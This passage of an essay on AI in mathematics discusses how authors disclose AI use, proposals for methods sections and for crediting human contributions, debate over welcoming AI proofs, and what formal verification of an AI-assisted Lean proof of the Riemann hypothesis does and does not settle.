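About a third of the papers reported using AI for the mathematics itself, and De Bie thinks the true figure is probably higher. It could be anywhere from 35%, if none of the 85 papers without statements used AI in that way, to 91%, if all of them did. Among the papers with statements, 79% reported mathematical use, but this rate shouldn't be extrapolated to the rest because authors who used no AI have less reason to mention it. De Bie therefore asks authors to say so explicitly when they used none. The sample also covers only one week and two fields.

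De Bie wrote individually to each of these papers' authors, about 300 people, and either asked them to add a statement or congratulated them on the one they had. By the time he published the count, he had received 33 replies. Several authors promised to add a statement when they revised their papers. One said that AI had found a connection they had missed between their doctoral thesis and another of their papers. Some refused to say which model they had used, and some replies were AI-generated.

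He recommends that authors name the model, the lemmas or sections it contributed to, and whether it was used for exploration, proof or review. In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) also recommends that authors describe what the software did, such as searching for counterexamples or repairing a proof, but that they normally leave out the product's name so that papers don't become advertisements. Exact details of the system could go in a separate record.

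Huiberts argues in *AI-assisted Proofs Come with Additional Responsibilities* that even a statement naming a model and three lemmas is not enough, because it assigns credit without describing a method. Mathematicians didn't need a methods section when they all worked in much the same way, by reading, thinking and talking at a whiteboard. Now that their methods differ, Huiberts wants papers to include one of about a page. It might report how many sessions with each model produced the key idea, what the work cost, which hints the author gave, and whether the model was right about where its ideas came from. Huiberts also wants the full transcripts to be available.

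Some of this information can be lost over time. Once a proof is public, new models may learn it, and nobody can then find out how easily a model would have found it without help.

A methods section could also make credit more accurate. Suppose two papers both state that an AI system proved Lemma 3. For the first paper, nine out of ten fresh sessions prove the lemma from its statement alone. For the second, only one session in two hundred succeeds, and only after the author has suggested a substitution. The disclosures are identical, but the second author contributed much more. The drawback is the cost of repeating sessions, which is low for a lemma but prohibitive for something like the $100,000 attack on HAWK.

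### Subtracting the machine's share

Guo proposes that, because AI is a tool, anyone assessing a paper as a human contribution should subtract every part that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if the author did it by hand. What remains might be the choice of problem, a decisive observation, a new concept, the organisation of a theory, or the acceptance of responsibility for the result.

Suppose a mathematician introduces a new definition and spends a summer proving three lemmas about it. If ordinary software could have proved the lemmas, she gets credit only for the definition. That seems harsh, but because the same baseline applies to every paper, authors gain nothing by hiding their use of AI, and nobody needs to detect it.

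The baseline changes as the software improves, so a lemma that counts in January may not count in June. A committee comparing two careers would have to decide which year's software to use. The tools must also reproduce the work without having seen it, which is harder to test after publication.

Guo's rule doesn't depend on AI being a tool. A committee that wants to know what one author contributed to a joint paper also has to subtract what the other author did, and this doesn't make the co-author a tool. If the rule were applied to the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge would get credit for choosing the problem, combining ideas and directing the search. Claude's chain of theta lifts wouldn't count towards his merit, which is reasonable, but the rule doesn't settle whether Claude deserves credit for it.

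Guo has separate reasons for calling AI "a tool, not a mathematical person". One is that, in August 2026, leading systems did well on a fixed set of reasoning puzzles but scored only about 8–30 on ARC-AGI-3, an interactive test with a human baseline of 100. That argument holds only while the scores stay low.

Guo's other reason depends less on the latest scores. Go programs that beat every human can still lose to simple strategies designed to exploit their blind spots, so excellent results on familiar kinds of problem don't show that a system's understanding is robust. But this weakness matters more for a system whose judgment people have to trust than for one that proposes proofs. If a program found a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis and then failed at an easy problem, its proof would still be correct.

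### Whether to welcome AI proofs

Juhász and Hugo Duminil-Copin disagree about the purpose of open problems. Juhász holds that mathematics should enlarge public knowledge and understanding, whoever or whatever makes the discoveries. Juhász argues that the public would be appalled if cancer researchers refused to use AI because they valued the experience of running experiments, so anyone who wants to keep AI away from certain problems should explain how the public would benefit. On this view, people could still admire a proof found without AI, as they admire handmade things.

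Duminil-Copin (2026), in *Care for a little more AI?*, agrees that AI should help with problems that have urgent applications, but asks whether mathematicians should welcome a flood of AI proofs everywhere else. His example is a conjecture from percolation theory about an endless grid of pipes, each open with probability p. When p is above a critical value, p_c, the grid contains an endless connected network of open pipes. The conjecture is that no such network exists when p is exactly p_c. In symbols, θ(p_c) = 0, where θ(p) is the probability that a given junction belongs to an endless network.

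Duminil-Copin worked on this conjecture for years and failed to prove it. While trying a simplified version, he met his main co-author in the field, who was attempting the same thing, and began a collaboration that led to a proof of the corresponding statement for a model of magnets. That work revived a technique that he and others later used to solve many problems. He expects AI to prove the original conjecture before people do, and he compares such a question to a lighthouse that guides mathematicians.

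This is good evidence that an unsolved problem can be productive. But Duminil-Copin is one of the most successful mathematicians alive, and others may have spent years on the same conjecture without producing anything. Juhász answers that solved problems usually lead to deeper ones, and that if solving a problem does harm, we should ask why the problem mattered. That answer is slightly hasty, because a chess puzzle can be worth setting even though its solution is worth nothing, and some conjectures may be valuable mainly for what people do while they are stuck. Alpöge himself described the end of the Riemann hypothesis as, for him, "a loss of a principal guiding light".

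The disagreement is also about how people collaborate. Duminil-Copin and his co-authors found each other because none could solve the problem alone. A mathematician who can get an answer from an AI system in an afternoon may have a better partner for that problem and less reason to look for a human one.

Juhász's case also assumes a proof that people can both check and read. He points out that such a proof makes new techniques available for others to study. On the day of its release, people could check the Riemann proof but not read it.

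### What a checked proof leaves undone

Formal verification replaces trust in the prover with trust in a checker. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes the relief this offers mathematicians, who have always feared that one small error will invalidate a proof. The change is larger for AI systems, because philosophers dispute whether a machine can testify to anything. With formal verification, nobody has to accept Claude's or Alpöge's word for the Riemann hypothesis. A reader who doubts both can run the checker's kernel on the proof, though she must then trust the people who wrote the kernel and those who vetted the formal statement of the theorem.

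Verification still requires some human judgment. Idrissi (2026) stresses in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* that someone must check that a formal statement means what people claim it means. This can take a lot of work. According to Xena, the formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that sorts the basic building blocks of symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions carefully.

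Idrissi uses language models heavily and sees no reason to let them prove a lemma but not a main theorem. He gives a promising argument to two or three other models and asks them to find mistakes, then reads it critically himself. Because different models tend to make the same errors, he doesn't treat their agreement as independent confirmation. He is happy for an AI system to supply the key idea of a proof, but he won't put his name on an argument just because it sounds convincing. He thinks an author should understand the mathematics and be able to explain it. Many journals require authors to answer for less, since their criteria let an author rely on colleagues for parts of a paper.

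Alpöge acknowledged that he couldn't fully meet Idrissi's standard in November. He published only the Lean code because he thought it inappropriate to post a huge document that nobody could read. The paper for an earlier result of his, on the geometry of the six-dimensional sphere, was nearly 100 pages long and written using Claude. The geometer Mohammed Abouzaid called it "so poorly written" in Quanta Magazine. Publishing only the code at least avoids presenting an unreadable text as an explanation.

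Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, traces the problem to two ideas of proof that mathematicians have long treated as one. David Hilbert defined a proof as a list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Mathematicians adopted this definition but kept writing proofs for human readers. While people wrote all the proofs, whoever produced one could usually explain it. The Lean proof fully satisfies Hilbert's definition, but perhaps nobody could have explained all of it when it appeared.

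So by 21 November many people knew *that* the Riemann hypothesis is true, but possibly no human knew *why*. Whether Alpöge and Claude together knew why depends, as with the chemist and her system, on whether Claude held the reasons Alpöge lacked *as reasons*. Knowing that the theorem is true doesn't require a joint knower, because each person who followed the checks has her own good grounds for believing it.

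Other mathematicians immediately began working on the explanation. By 22 November Rubinstein had a 265-page draft guide, written with help from Claude and two other AI systems. It traces the hypothesis back to one main inequality, and that inequality back to thirteen further assumptions, none of which the draft proves outright. On 25 November a version of the Lean proof appeared with about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, and it also passed Rubinstein's checks. Shortening a proof may be a first step towards understanding it.

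Speed can also work against understanding. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports a large, coordinated effort to formalize mathematics in Lean, but warns that a rushed, poorly executed effort would probably cause lasting damage. Even if its proofs were correct, a library that people couldn't use would be of little help to later mathematicians.

A kernel cannot be accountable either. If someone showed that a central step in the Riemann proof came from an uncredited paper, the code would still compile. Somebody would have to admit the omission and correct the record, and mathematicians would expect Alpöge to do so, even for the parts he says were Claude's.
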